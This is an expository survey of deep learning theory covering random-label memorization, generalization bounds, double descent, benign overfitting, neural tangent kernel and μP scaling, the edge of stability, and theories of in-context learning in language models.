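In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea by training the same networks, with the same settings, on real data and on a copy with random labels. In the copy, a photograph of a cat might be labeled "truck". Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them.

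They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and switched off regularization for these runs:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
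| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining pattern and memorized the random labels.

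The result held on ImageNet too. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million labels drawn at random from a thousand categories. Its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, about the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Regularization helped but wasn't essential. Removing it lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 78% to 60%, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. The ImageNet network still memorized 91% of the random labels when trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights.

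Any explanation that applies equally to both runs can't account for the difference between them. This disposes of several candidates:

- The VC dimension depends only on the network, which was the same in both runs.
- Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random labels on the training inputs. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and it is near its maximum of 1, where the bound is useless.
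- Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example could change the result in the worst case. It takes no account of the labels.
- Easy training can't be the cause of generalization, because training on random labels was also easy.

The experiment is also evidence that gradient descent isn't limited to simple functions, since a simple function could not have fit the random labels.

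Explanations that depend on the labels remain possible. For instance, training on true labels might produce smaller weights. Zhang and colleagues examined this idea in linear models, where gradient descent that starts from zero finds, of all the weights that fit the data exactly, the ones with the smallest norm (their length as a vector). Such a model had an error rate of only 1.2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without regularization. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. Small weights may be part of the explanation, but a smaller norm doesn't predict which model will do better.

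*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can give a network a useful start when it later trains on real labels. The network must therefore learn something about the images as well as memorize the random labels.

### Bounds that depend on the data

A few months after the random-label paper, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave error bounds below 100% for networks with far more parameters than training examples. It used a PAC-Bayes theorem, a kind of result that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. The resulting bound depends on how precisely one has to specify the weights that training found, rather than on everything the network could have learned.

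The calculation starts with a broad cloud of possible weights, P, chosen before training. After training, one spreads the learned weights out into a second cloud, Q, as wide as possible without causing many errors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much information it takes to get from the first cloud to the second. A simplified form of the theorem is

test error ≤ training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)] / [2(n − 1)] )

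with probability at least 1 − δ, where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks had 471,000 parameters and learned from 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Its divergence was only 5,144. With a training error of 0.028 and δ = 0.025, the formula gives 0.028 + 0.217 = 0.245. A tighter version brought this down to 0.161.

Across six networks the bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the real error was about 3%. On random labels the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became useless, as it should when nothing has been learned. The VC dimension can't distinguish real labels from random ones. However, the task was easy, the bounds were several times the real error, and they applied to networks with random noise in their weights. Dziugaite and Roy showed that gradient descent had reached a wide region of good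 solutions, but they didn't explain why it finds such regions.

A related bound replaces the divergence with the trained model's compressed size. Suppose a network makes no errors on 1.2 million training images and can be compressed to 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. The bound guarantees a test error of at most about 15%, however many parameters the network had before compression. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) points to versions of these bounds that give meaningful guarantees even for language models with billions of parameters.

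### The case against uniform convergence

The VC bound relies on uniform convergence, a technique that covers every classifier in a class at once. After 2016 many theorists kept this technique but applied it to smaller classes, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that some of the resulting bounds got worse with more data. In their MNIST experiments, ten times as many examples cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of almost 5. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

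Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, in certain cases, no choice of class would help. This held even when the class contained only classifiers that training produces, all of them nearly perfect on new data.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, which reveals the label, and a very long noise part. Training adds up the inputs, with their signs adjusted to match the labels, so the weights contain a copy of every training example's noise. Count a score as positive if it favours the right answer:

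- A new input scores about 4 from the signal and almost nothing from the noise, because its noise is nearly perpendicular to all the noise seen in training.
- A training input scores about 4 + 32 = 36, because its noise matches the copy in the weights.
- A training input with its noise reversed scores about 4 − 32 = −28, which is wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole training set therefore produces a data set on which the classifier is always wrong. That data set was as likely to be drawn as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover it and allow for a gap of nearly 100%, even though the classifier makes almost no mistakes on new data.

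Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They conjectured that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions make the bound useless but hardly affect accuracy on new data.

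The argument covers only constructed examples trained without explicit regularization, and only bounds that control the gap between training and test error in both directions, so it doesn't prove that uniform convergence can't explain deep learning in general. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) later avoided the problem for linear regression by applying a uniform bound only to models that fit the training data exactly. This was enough to prove that the smallest-norm fit can approach the best possible error.

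### Double descent

Other researchers studied how test error changes as a model grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve because small models miss the pattern and large ones fit the noise, so the best size is in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the U is only the first part of the curve. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, a pattern they called double descent. When trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, a simple model with 10,000 adjustable features predicted no better than guessing. With many more features, its error fell below the bottom of the U.

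Linear regression shows why. Suppose there are n = 100 training examples and p independent, normally distributed inputs of equal size, and the answers contain random noise with variance 1. If several sets of weights fit equally well, choose the one with the smallest norm. The average squared error that the noise adds to new predictions is

p / (n − p − 1) when p is below 99, and n / (p − n − 1) when p is above 101.

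| Inputs (p) | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 10 inputs, the noise in 100 answers mostly averages out. With about 100 inputs, essentially only one set of weights fits the answers exactly, and it must reproduce the noise using input directions that hardly vary in the training data. This requires very large weights, which make predictions for new examples very inaccurate. With 10,000 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all the inputs.

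Belkin and colleagues illustrated the same effect with a curve through ten points. When they increased the number of features from 40 to 4,000, the norm of the weights fell from about 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) showed that adding data can increase error near the peak. With 200 inputs, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 198 raises the error due to noise from about 1 to 198. The paper traces similar observations back to 1995, decades before deep learning made the phenomenon famous.

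Double descent is compatible with the older mathematics. As Zhao explains, test error still splits into bias and variance, and the only surprise is that variance can fall again after the threshold. A bigger model still isn't always better, because the curve depends on the noise, the data and the training method.

It is less clear how much double descent matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because suitable regularization removes the peak. Demonstrations on modern image networks often use deliberately wrong labels. In one experiment, reproduced in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), 15% of the labels were wrong.

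It is even unclear which side of the peak AlexNet is on. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take a billion parameters, one for each combination of image and category, which would put AlexNet in the classical part of the curve. But Zhang and colleagues' network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with fewer than 25 million parameters. Evidently, a network needs far fewer parameters to get the label right than to match all thousand outputs exactly.

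### Benign overfitting

The regression table doesn't show that a huge model can fit noise harmlessly and still be useless, because the smallest-norm fit spreads the signal thinly as well as the noise. With 100 examples and 10,000 equally strong inputs, its estimate of each weight is on average only 1% of the true value.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when overfitting doesn't harm predictions. The signal has to lie in a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and the inputs must vary only a little in very many other directions.

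For example, let the first input be +1 or −1, and let the right answer be 3 times that input plus noise of typical size 1. Add 10,000 irrelevant inputs, each +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The smallest-norm fit to 100 examples then works roughly as follows:

1. It gives the first input a weight of about 2.97, because using one strong input takes much less weight than using thousands of weak ones.
2. Suppose a training example has a first input of +1 and an answer of 4. The first input accounts for 2.97, which leaves 1.03.
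3. The fit makes up the 1.03 with the irrelevant inputs. Their pattern of signs is almost unique to this example, so it works like a serial number under which the fit can store the leftover noise.
4. A new example has a different pattern, which matches each stored one only by chance. The leftovers from all 100 examples together shift its prediction by only about 0.1.

The model has memorized noise of size 1, and its predictions suffer by about a tenth of that.

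Bartlett and colleagues' theorem makes this general. Up to constant factors, the damage from noise with variance σ² is

σ² (k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. In the example it is 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. The second term is small only if there are many more weak directions than training examples, so in this setting overparameterization is a requirement for harmless overfitting.

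This answers part of Breiman's 1995 question about why heavily parameterized networks don't overfit. They may well overfit, in that they memorize noise, but without much harm. The linear case scores well on the four grades of theory. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived the double descent curve precisely for linear regression and for a network with random, fixed first-layer weights in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Such results predict where the peak will be.

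Researchers can mainly describe double descent in deep networks where every layer learns, though they can make some rough predictions. Belkin and colleagues expected the peak for a small network to occur where the number of parameters equaled the number of examples times the number of classes, and found it there. Theory gave engineers little help with design, since they were already using very large networks. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning*, conjecture that the same principles explain real networks, but their detailed results are for networks that behave almost like linear models. As late as November 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* described a complete theory of double descent as elusive.

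### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS for a ten-year-old paper on random features, the method Belkin and colleagues later used to produce their clearest double descent curves. Rahimi argued in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking, but they also believed in cures that didn't work. He thought alchemy was tolerable for photo-sharing apps but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

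One of his examples was batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. People said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", a term that few could define. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT supported his complaint when they found that the technique's benefits had little to do with this effect.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering often comes before theory, as when people built telescopes before they understood optics and steam engines before they understood thermodynamics. He also warned that insisting on theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked. His account is only partly fair to those researchers, who also had practical reasons to prefer support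 vector machines.

The two positions are largely compatible. LeCun was right that a lack of theory is a poor reason to stop using something that works. But Rahimi asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, and the random-label study, which Recht co-wrote, is a good example of what such experiments can achieve. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland gave a 2023 talk on the history of AI winters, the periods when interest and funding collapsed. He asked whether the field's rejection of science might cause a winter for machine learning theory.

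### How the 2016 result looks in 2026

Most researchers now accept the experiment but disagree about how much rethinking it called for. Wilson argues that it called for none, and that the field had relied on the wrong part of its existing theory. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already allowed for very flexible models that are biased toward simple solutions, and such models can fit random labels and still generalize from real ones. Wilson reproduced the pattern with a 150th-order polynomial whose higher-order terms are penalized more heavily.

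In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) agree that the experiment refuted no theorem. The classical results guarantee generalization if the class of models is simple, and for deep networks it isn't. But they think the newer explanation has a gap. The classical theorems link the simplicity of a class to generalization without assuming that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. A model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since a function that is short to write in one notation may be long in another.

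Sterkenburg and colleagues think compression bounds don't close this gap. Such a bound is low only if the models that fit the data are compressible, and the theorem doesn't explain why they should be. Wilson's account therefore still needs an assumption about real data. They consider several candidates, including that the world is simple and that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it.

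This seems to be the main question the experiment left open. A bound can show that a particular network has found a simple pattern, but a theory that predicts success in advance would also have to describe which patterns real photographs and text contain and explain why gradient descent finds them.

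## The theory of very wide networks, 2018 to 2026

Theorists have come closest to following gradient descent exactly in very wide networks. A layer's width is its number of units, and the mathematics gets simpler as the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which works well for the gas in a real container.

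The simplification comes from adding up many small contributions. Before training, a network's weights are random. If a unit sums n inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, the total typically has a size of about √n. Dividing by √n keeps that size near 1 at any width, and by the central limit theorem the distribution approaches a bell curve as n grows. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traces this line of work to Radford Neal, who worked out in 1994 what kind of random function an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer computes. Others extended the result to deep networks in 2017 and 2018, but it didn't explain what happens once training changes the weights.

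### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave an answer for deep networks. It is easiest to derive by replacing the network's output f with a linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for input x would change if each parameter increased slightly. The approximation is linear in the parameters but can still be a complicated function of x.

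Now take one step of gradient descent on a training example x′ with right answer y′, using half the squared error as the loss. The parameters change by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′; θ₀). Substituting this into the approximation gives the change in the output for any other input x:

change in f(x) = −η K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), determines how much correcting the output for one input changes the output for another. For example, if the output for x′ is too low by 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and K(x, x′) is 0.5, then the output for x rises by 0.1.

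The approximation soon fails in an ordinary network because the slopes change as the parameters move. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on the random starting parameters, so one can calculate it from the network's design. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, which is closely related to the method behind support vector machines.

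With squared error, the whole course of training has an exact solution. The error splits into components, and component i shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ(i)t), where t is training time and λ(i) is the strength of the kernel's response to that component. At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%. The components that shrink fastest tend to be simple patterns, so stopping training early can let the network learn them without fitting much of the noise.

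This bears on two questions Breiman asked in 1995: when to stop training, and why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum. At infinite width, backpropagation can't get stuck in a poor local minimum if the kernel meets a technical condition. Jacot and colleagues proved that the condition holds for inputs of equal length.

The linear theory also makes good quantitative predictions about the networks it describes. Researchers can calculate a network's expected test error in advance from the structure of the data, and these calculations reproduce double descent and some scaling laws. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after pretraining, is nearly linear.

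But the linear theory leaves out feature learning. In the infinite-width limit, each hidden unit responds to inputs after training just as it did at random initialization. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of real networks, because it makes pretraining useless. Replacing the last layer of a pretrained network and training the new layer on another task would work no better than using random features. Yang and Hu tested this on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The embeddings of American cities and states separated into two groups in a limit that allows feature learning, but were essentially random in the NTK limit.

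Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, gives an example in which a fixed kernel needs far more data than a network that learns features. The right answer depends on only one direction in a d-dimensional input space, through a linear term and a small cubic term. A fixed kernel learns the two terms separately and needs on the order of d³ examples for the cubic one, or 125,000 if d is 50. A network that learns features can find the direction from the linear term, which makes the cubic term fairly easy to learn. Ringel also notes that networks approach the fixed-kernel limit only when they have many more units per layer than training examples, which is very unrealistic.

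### A limit in which features move

In 2018 several groups studied a different limit, called mean-field after a method in physics that replaces many individual interactions with their average. They divided the output by n instead of √n and tracked how the distribution of weights across the units changed during training.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why this matters. Its output is

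f(x) = s Σ v(j) φ(u(j)x)

where the sum runs over n hidden units, φ is the nonlinear function and s is either 1/√n or 1/n. Let n be 10,000, let all the weights start at a size of about 1 with random signs, and suppose that one training step should change the output by about 1.

| | s = 1/√n | s = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Change in each weight u(j) | about 0.01 | about 1 |
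| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |

With s = 1/√n, the slope of the output with respect to each u(j) is about 0.01, so a learning rate of 1 moves each weight by about 0.01. This changes each unit's contribution to the output by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But gradient descent moves all 10,000 weights in the direction that helps, so the contributions add up to 1, and the network learns something although no unit changes much. With s = 1/n, each unit has a hundredth of that influence on the output. To change the output by the same amount, the weights must move about as far as their original size, so the features change.

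The effect also occurs in finite networks. In an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When its output had a small multiplier, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that mattered. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the error still fell, but the weights hardly moved. Researchers call these "rich" and "lazy" training, respectively.

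For a few years, however, mean-field theory covered only networks with one hidden layer.

### From signal propagation to μP

The tools for deeper networks came partly from Google Brain, where Ben Poole, Sam Schoenholz and others studied how signals travel through a deep network before training. A signal that grows by 10% at each layer is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 layers, while one that shrinks by 10% at each layer almost disappears. The researchers tracked the typical size of the signals from layer to layer and worked out which starting weights avoid both outcomes.

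Greg Yang of Microsoft, who had collaborated with Schoenholz, extended this approach to training in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. He wrote out the whole computation, including every training step, as matrix multiplications and simple functions that act on one number at a time. A general theorem then gives the distribution of the numbers in each layer at infinite width.

Yang and Hu used the method to classify rules that multiply the starting weights and learning rates by powers of the width. Some of these rules make training diverge, and others prevent the network from learning anything. Yang and Hu proved that each of the rest leads either to feature learning or to a fixed kernel, but not both. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

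The default settings in common software lead to a fixed kernel as width grows. Real networks with these settings learn features only because their width is finite. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization (μP), which lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging.

μP also promised to make tuning cheaper. Developers have to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights, before training begins, and they can't afford to try many values on a very large model. Suppose they find that a learning rate of 0.003 works best for a transformer of width 256, and they want to train one of width 8,192, which is 32 times wider. With the optimizer Adam, μP prescribes these changes:

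| Part of the model | Learning rate at width 256 | Learning rate at width 8,192 | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.003 | 0.003 | same size |
| Hidden layers | 0.003 | 0.000094 | 5.7 times smaller |
| Output layer | 0.003 | 0.000094 | 32 times smaller |

Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. A hidden unit in the narrow model adds up 256 inputs. If each input has a size of about 1 and all the weight changes push the total in the same direction, one step changes the total by 256 × 0.003 = 0.77. A unit in the wide model has 32 times as many inputs, so the same learning rate would change its total by 24.6, which could wreck training. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the change back to 0.77. The contributions of the random starting weights partly cancel, so the starting weights in the hidden layers need to shrink only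 by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. Looking up a word's embedding involves no sum over the width, so the embedding's learning rate stays the same.

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole model would therefore be a poor substitute, since the embeddings would hardly learn. μP also changes the attention mechanism, which compares pieces of text by taking dot products of d-dimensional vectors. Transformers normally divide these products by √d, which is right for random vectors. μP divides by d instead, because training makes the vectors correlated.

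Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the idea in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). On a small image task with ordinary gradient descent, the best learning rate under default settings shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

### The GPT-3 test

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers shrank the width to 256, which left a proxy model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. They trained the proxy 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The full model trained on 300 billion. Since the cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, tuning cost

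40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.07

or 7% of the cost of training the full model once. The new model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. On most tasks it performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters.

Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the models. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions. The new model also had a different learning-rate schedule and needed higher-precision arithmetic because its first training runs kept diverging. It is still impressive that settings chosen on such a small model worked this well on the large one.

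The theory doesn't fully explain this success. The method is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a width where the model itself is still far from its limit. Otherwise there would be no reason to train a larger one. *Tensor Programs V* didn't explain why the learning rate settles first. Simon and colleagues describe later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly under μP and approximately determine the best settings, but this explanation is incomplete. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout, don't transfer well.

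### Depth and mixture-of-experts models

μP was a theory of width, and depth needed its own rule. Each block of a transformer adds its result to a running total. With L layers, one can keep the total under control by multiplying each result by 1/√L or by 1/L. Yang and colleagues had argued that 1/√L worked best in practice and that no choice would let settings transfer across depths. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that with 1/L they did transfer, from 2 layers to 128. Models with 1.9 billion parameters needed about 12% less computing power than under μP to reach the same loss when each method used its best shape, and 34% less at 179 layers. Here the mathematics had narrowed the choice to two serious candidates, and experiments picked the one that a leading theorist had rejected.

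By 2024, theorists had also worked out limits for attention with many heads, the parts that compare pieces of text in parallel. Mixture-of-experts models were harder. In these models, a router sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so the model can have many parameters without using them all for every token. In August 2025, *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* still described extending μP to these models as an open challenge.

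Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, derived what happens when the width, the depth, and the number and size of the experts all go to infinity. In this limit, training depends on the share of experts that are active, but not on the total number of experts or their size. Hyperparameters should therefore transfer between models with the same share. In experiments, they transferred from models with 38 million active parameters to models with about 2 billion total parameters. Most of these runs used only a billion tokens, though hyperparameters from short runs also worked well in longer ones. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a different set of rules, so it isn't settled which rules are right.

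### The edge of stability

μP tells developers how to adjust the learning rate to the size of the model, but not what a given learning rate does during training. The textbook answer comes from a simple bowl-shaped loss, ½aw², where a is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so w jumps from side to side but approaches zero. With a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1 and w grows without limit. The boundary is a curvature of 2/η, here 20.

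One would therefore choose a learning rate small enough for the steepest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness adapts to the learning rate, η. When typical networks train on the full data set at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there. They called this state the edge of stability, and training continues in it without diverging.

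Alex Damian and colleagues explained the second half of this pattern in 2022. When the sharpness exceeds the boundary, the weights swing back and forth. Because a real loss isn't an exact bowl, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and showed that the weights then follow a smooth path, as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness. Simon and colleagues report that the predicted paths closely match those of real networks for several optimizers.

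Researchers took about four years to go from describing a regularity to making accurate predictions. But the predictions are for training on the full data set at each step, whereas developers of large models use small random batches. Researchers also can't yet explain why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### How much of the gap has closed

μP is probably the best case of deep learning theory catching up with practice. The LessWrong post calls it perhaps the field's clearest application, and adds that some people would say the only one. Yang and Hu derived it eight years after AlexNet, and the GPT-3 test came two years later. It took longer to reach mixture-of-experts language models, whose modern form dates from 2017. Most of the work carried over from simple networks to transformers and from one optimizer to another, so a new paradigm that still trained wide networks by gradient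 descent could probably keep much of it.

μP reaches the highest of the four grades of theory, since engineers can use it to choose settings, but only for a narrow question. As the post points out, none of this work explains why networks generalize even though, as the random-label experiment showed, they can memorize anything. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, write that the field still lacks a simple way to predict which features a deep network will select from layer to layer. They propose one, in which each layer picks out the simple patterns most closely related to the right answers. So far it mainly describes the early part of training on small image tasks.

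A sceptic could also say that engineers would have found the same rules by trial and error. Some evidence supports this. Dey and colleagues cite methods developed by experiment that agree with μP's rules for width. Google successfully trained T5 language models of 220 million to 11 billion parameters with the same settings, and *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this worked because the optimizer happened to scale its steps in nearly the right way. Developers can also tune several small models, fit a curve to the best settings and extend the curve to a large model.

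However, the rules for different layers have to change together. If some settings scale wrongly, the best values of the others shift to compensate, so an engineer who corrected one at a time might see little benefit and give up. Engineers would probably still have found the width rules eventually, since they only had to choose a few exponents. They would have been less likely to guess that the size and number of experts can change without new tuning as long as the active share stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues say that the rough scaling arguments behind μP couldn't have justified this, and that the full calculation of the limit was needed.

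## What language models do that earlier theory did not cover

The theory of wide networks helps engineers choose a learning rate for a language model, but it doesn't explain why a network trained to predict text can also translate French or write a program. Language models differ from the networks that theorists studied before 2020 in their data, objective and use. Some of these differences may amount to a new regime, in which the old explanations no longer hold, but others may not.

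### What changed

Language models see most of their training text only once, whereas the networks in the random-label experiment saw the same photographs many times and could memorize them. When a model reads a passage for the first time, its error on that passage is already a test error, so there is hardly any gap between training and test error to explain. These models are also not always overparameterized. The full-size GPT-3 model in the μP test trained on about 45 tokens per parameter. Earlier theory still applies, and the puzzle that occupied theorists after 2016 mostly goes away. But it could return. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that training collections are already about as large as the accessible internet, so developers may have to repeat text.

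The standard bounds require independent examples from a single source, and this classical assumption fails for web text. Each word depends on the ones before it, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Black Box* that web text mixes many sources of uneven quality.

Developers also train these models to predict text and then use them for other tasks. Earlier theory mostly does not cover this, because a guarantee about average prediction error implies little about any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Learning to multiply perfectly would lower its average loss by ln(100)/10,000, or about 0.0005, which is negligible compared with an average loss of about 2.

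Theorists had results for models trained on one kind of data and used on another. In the best-known bound, which Zhao presents, the error on the new data is at most the sum of three terms: the error on the old data, a measure of how well the models under consideration can distinguish the two kinds of data, and the lowest combined error any one of those models achieves on both. But this bound is for a classifier that does the same task throughout, and it isn't clear how to measure its terms when the old data is web text and the new data is a request to fix a computer program. Boaz Barak of Harvard gave MIT Technology Review a harder example, in which a model learns to solve math problems in English, is trained on some French literature, and can then solve math problems in French.

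A user can get new behavior from a trained model by changing only the prompt. Classical theory can accommodate this by treating the whole prompt as one long input, but it doesn't explain how a model with fixed weights can learn a task from five examples in the prompt.

Finally, language models learn from human language, whereas most exact results in deep learning theory assume much simpler data, such as vectors of random numbers. Belkin told MIT Technology Review that theorists seemed to have explained the basics, but then models learned to speak 100 languages and "it turned out we weren't even scratching the surface".

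### Can a transformer learn a new task from a prompt?

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, an ability they called in-context learning. If the prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then gives "chien", the model continues with "dog". But GPT-3 was trained on a lot of French text, so it may only have recognized a task it had already learned.

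Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on made-up tasks, each a random linear function of 20 numbers. The prompt listed some inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output the model had to predict. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a model with 9.5 million parameters had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, is exact from 20 examples on.

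The model can't have done this by memorizing functions. Its training included 32 million of them, but using the best match among these would have given an error of about 0.2. Training on only 10,000 functions worked about as well, although the best match would then have given an error of 0.5. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers to learn small neural networks and decision trees in context, and on decision trees the transformer beat the standard algorithms.

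So a transformer can contain a learning algorithm. However, Garg and colleagues trained theirs to learn from examples in its prompt, whereas GPT-3 was trained only to continue ordinary text.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests why training on ordinary text might be enough for a model to learn from examples in its prompt. Documents stick to a subject and a format, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing to predict the text well. Given a prompt full of examples, the model likewise infers the hidden "concept" they share and continues accordingly.

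For example, suppose the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then "Marie Curie was". The model could continue with a nationality or an occupation. Suppose it initially gives nationality a probability of 10%, and each example is five times as likely if the concept is nationality as if it is occupation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of nationality rises to 36% after one example, 74% after two and 93% after three.

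The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. In a biography, "German" might precede "physicist", but hardly ever "Mahatma Gandhi". These unlikely transitions could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become as good as possible with enough examples if, for every wrong concept,

evidence per example against the wrong concept > largest error per example from the strange format

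Both sides are in logarithmic units, so the evidence in the example is ln 5, or about 1.6. The theorem would guarantee that the right concept eventually becomes the most probable if the format could cancel at most 1 unit of this evidence, but not if it could cancel 2.

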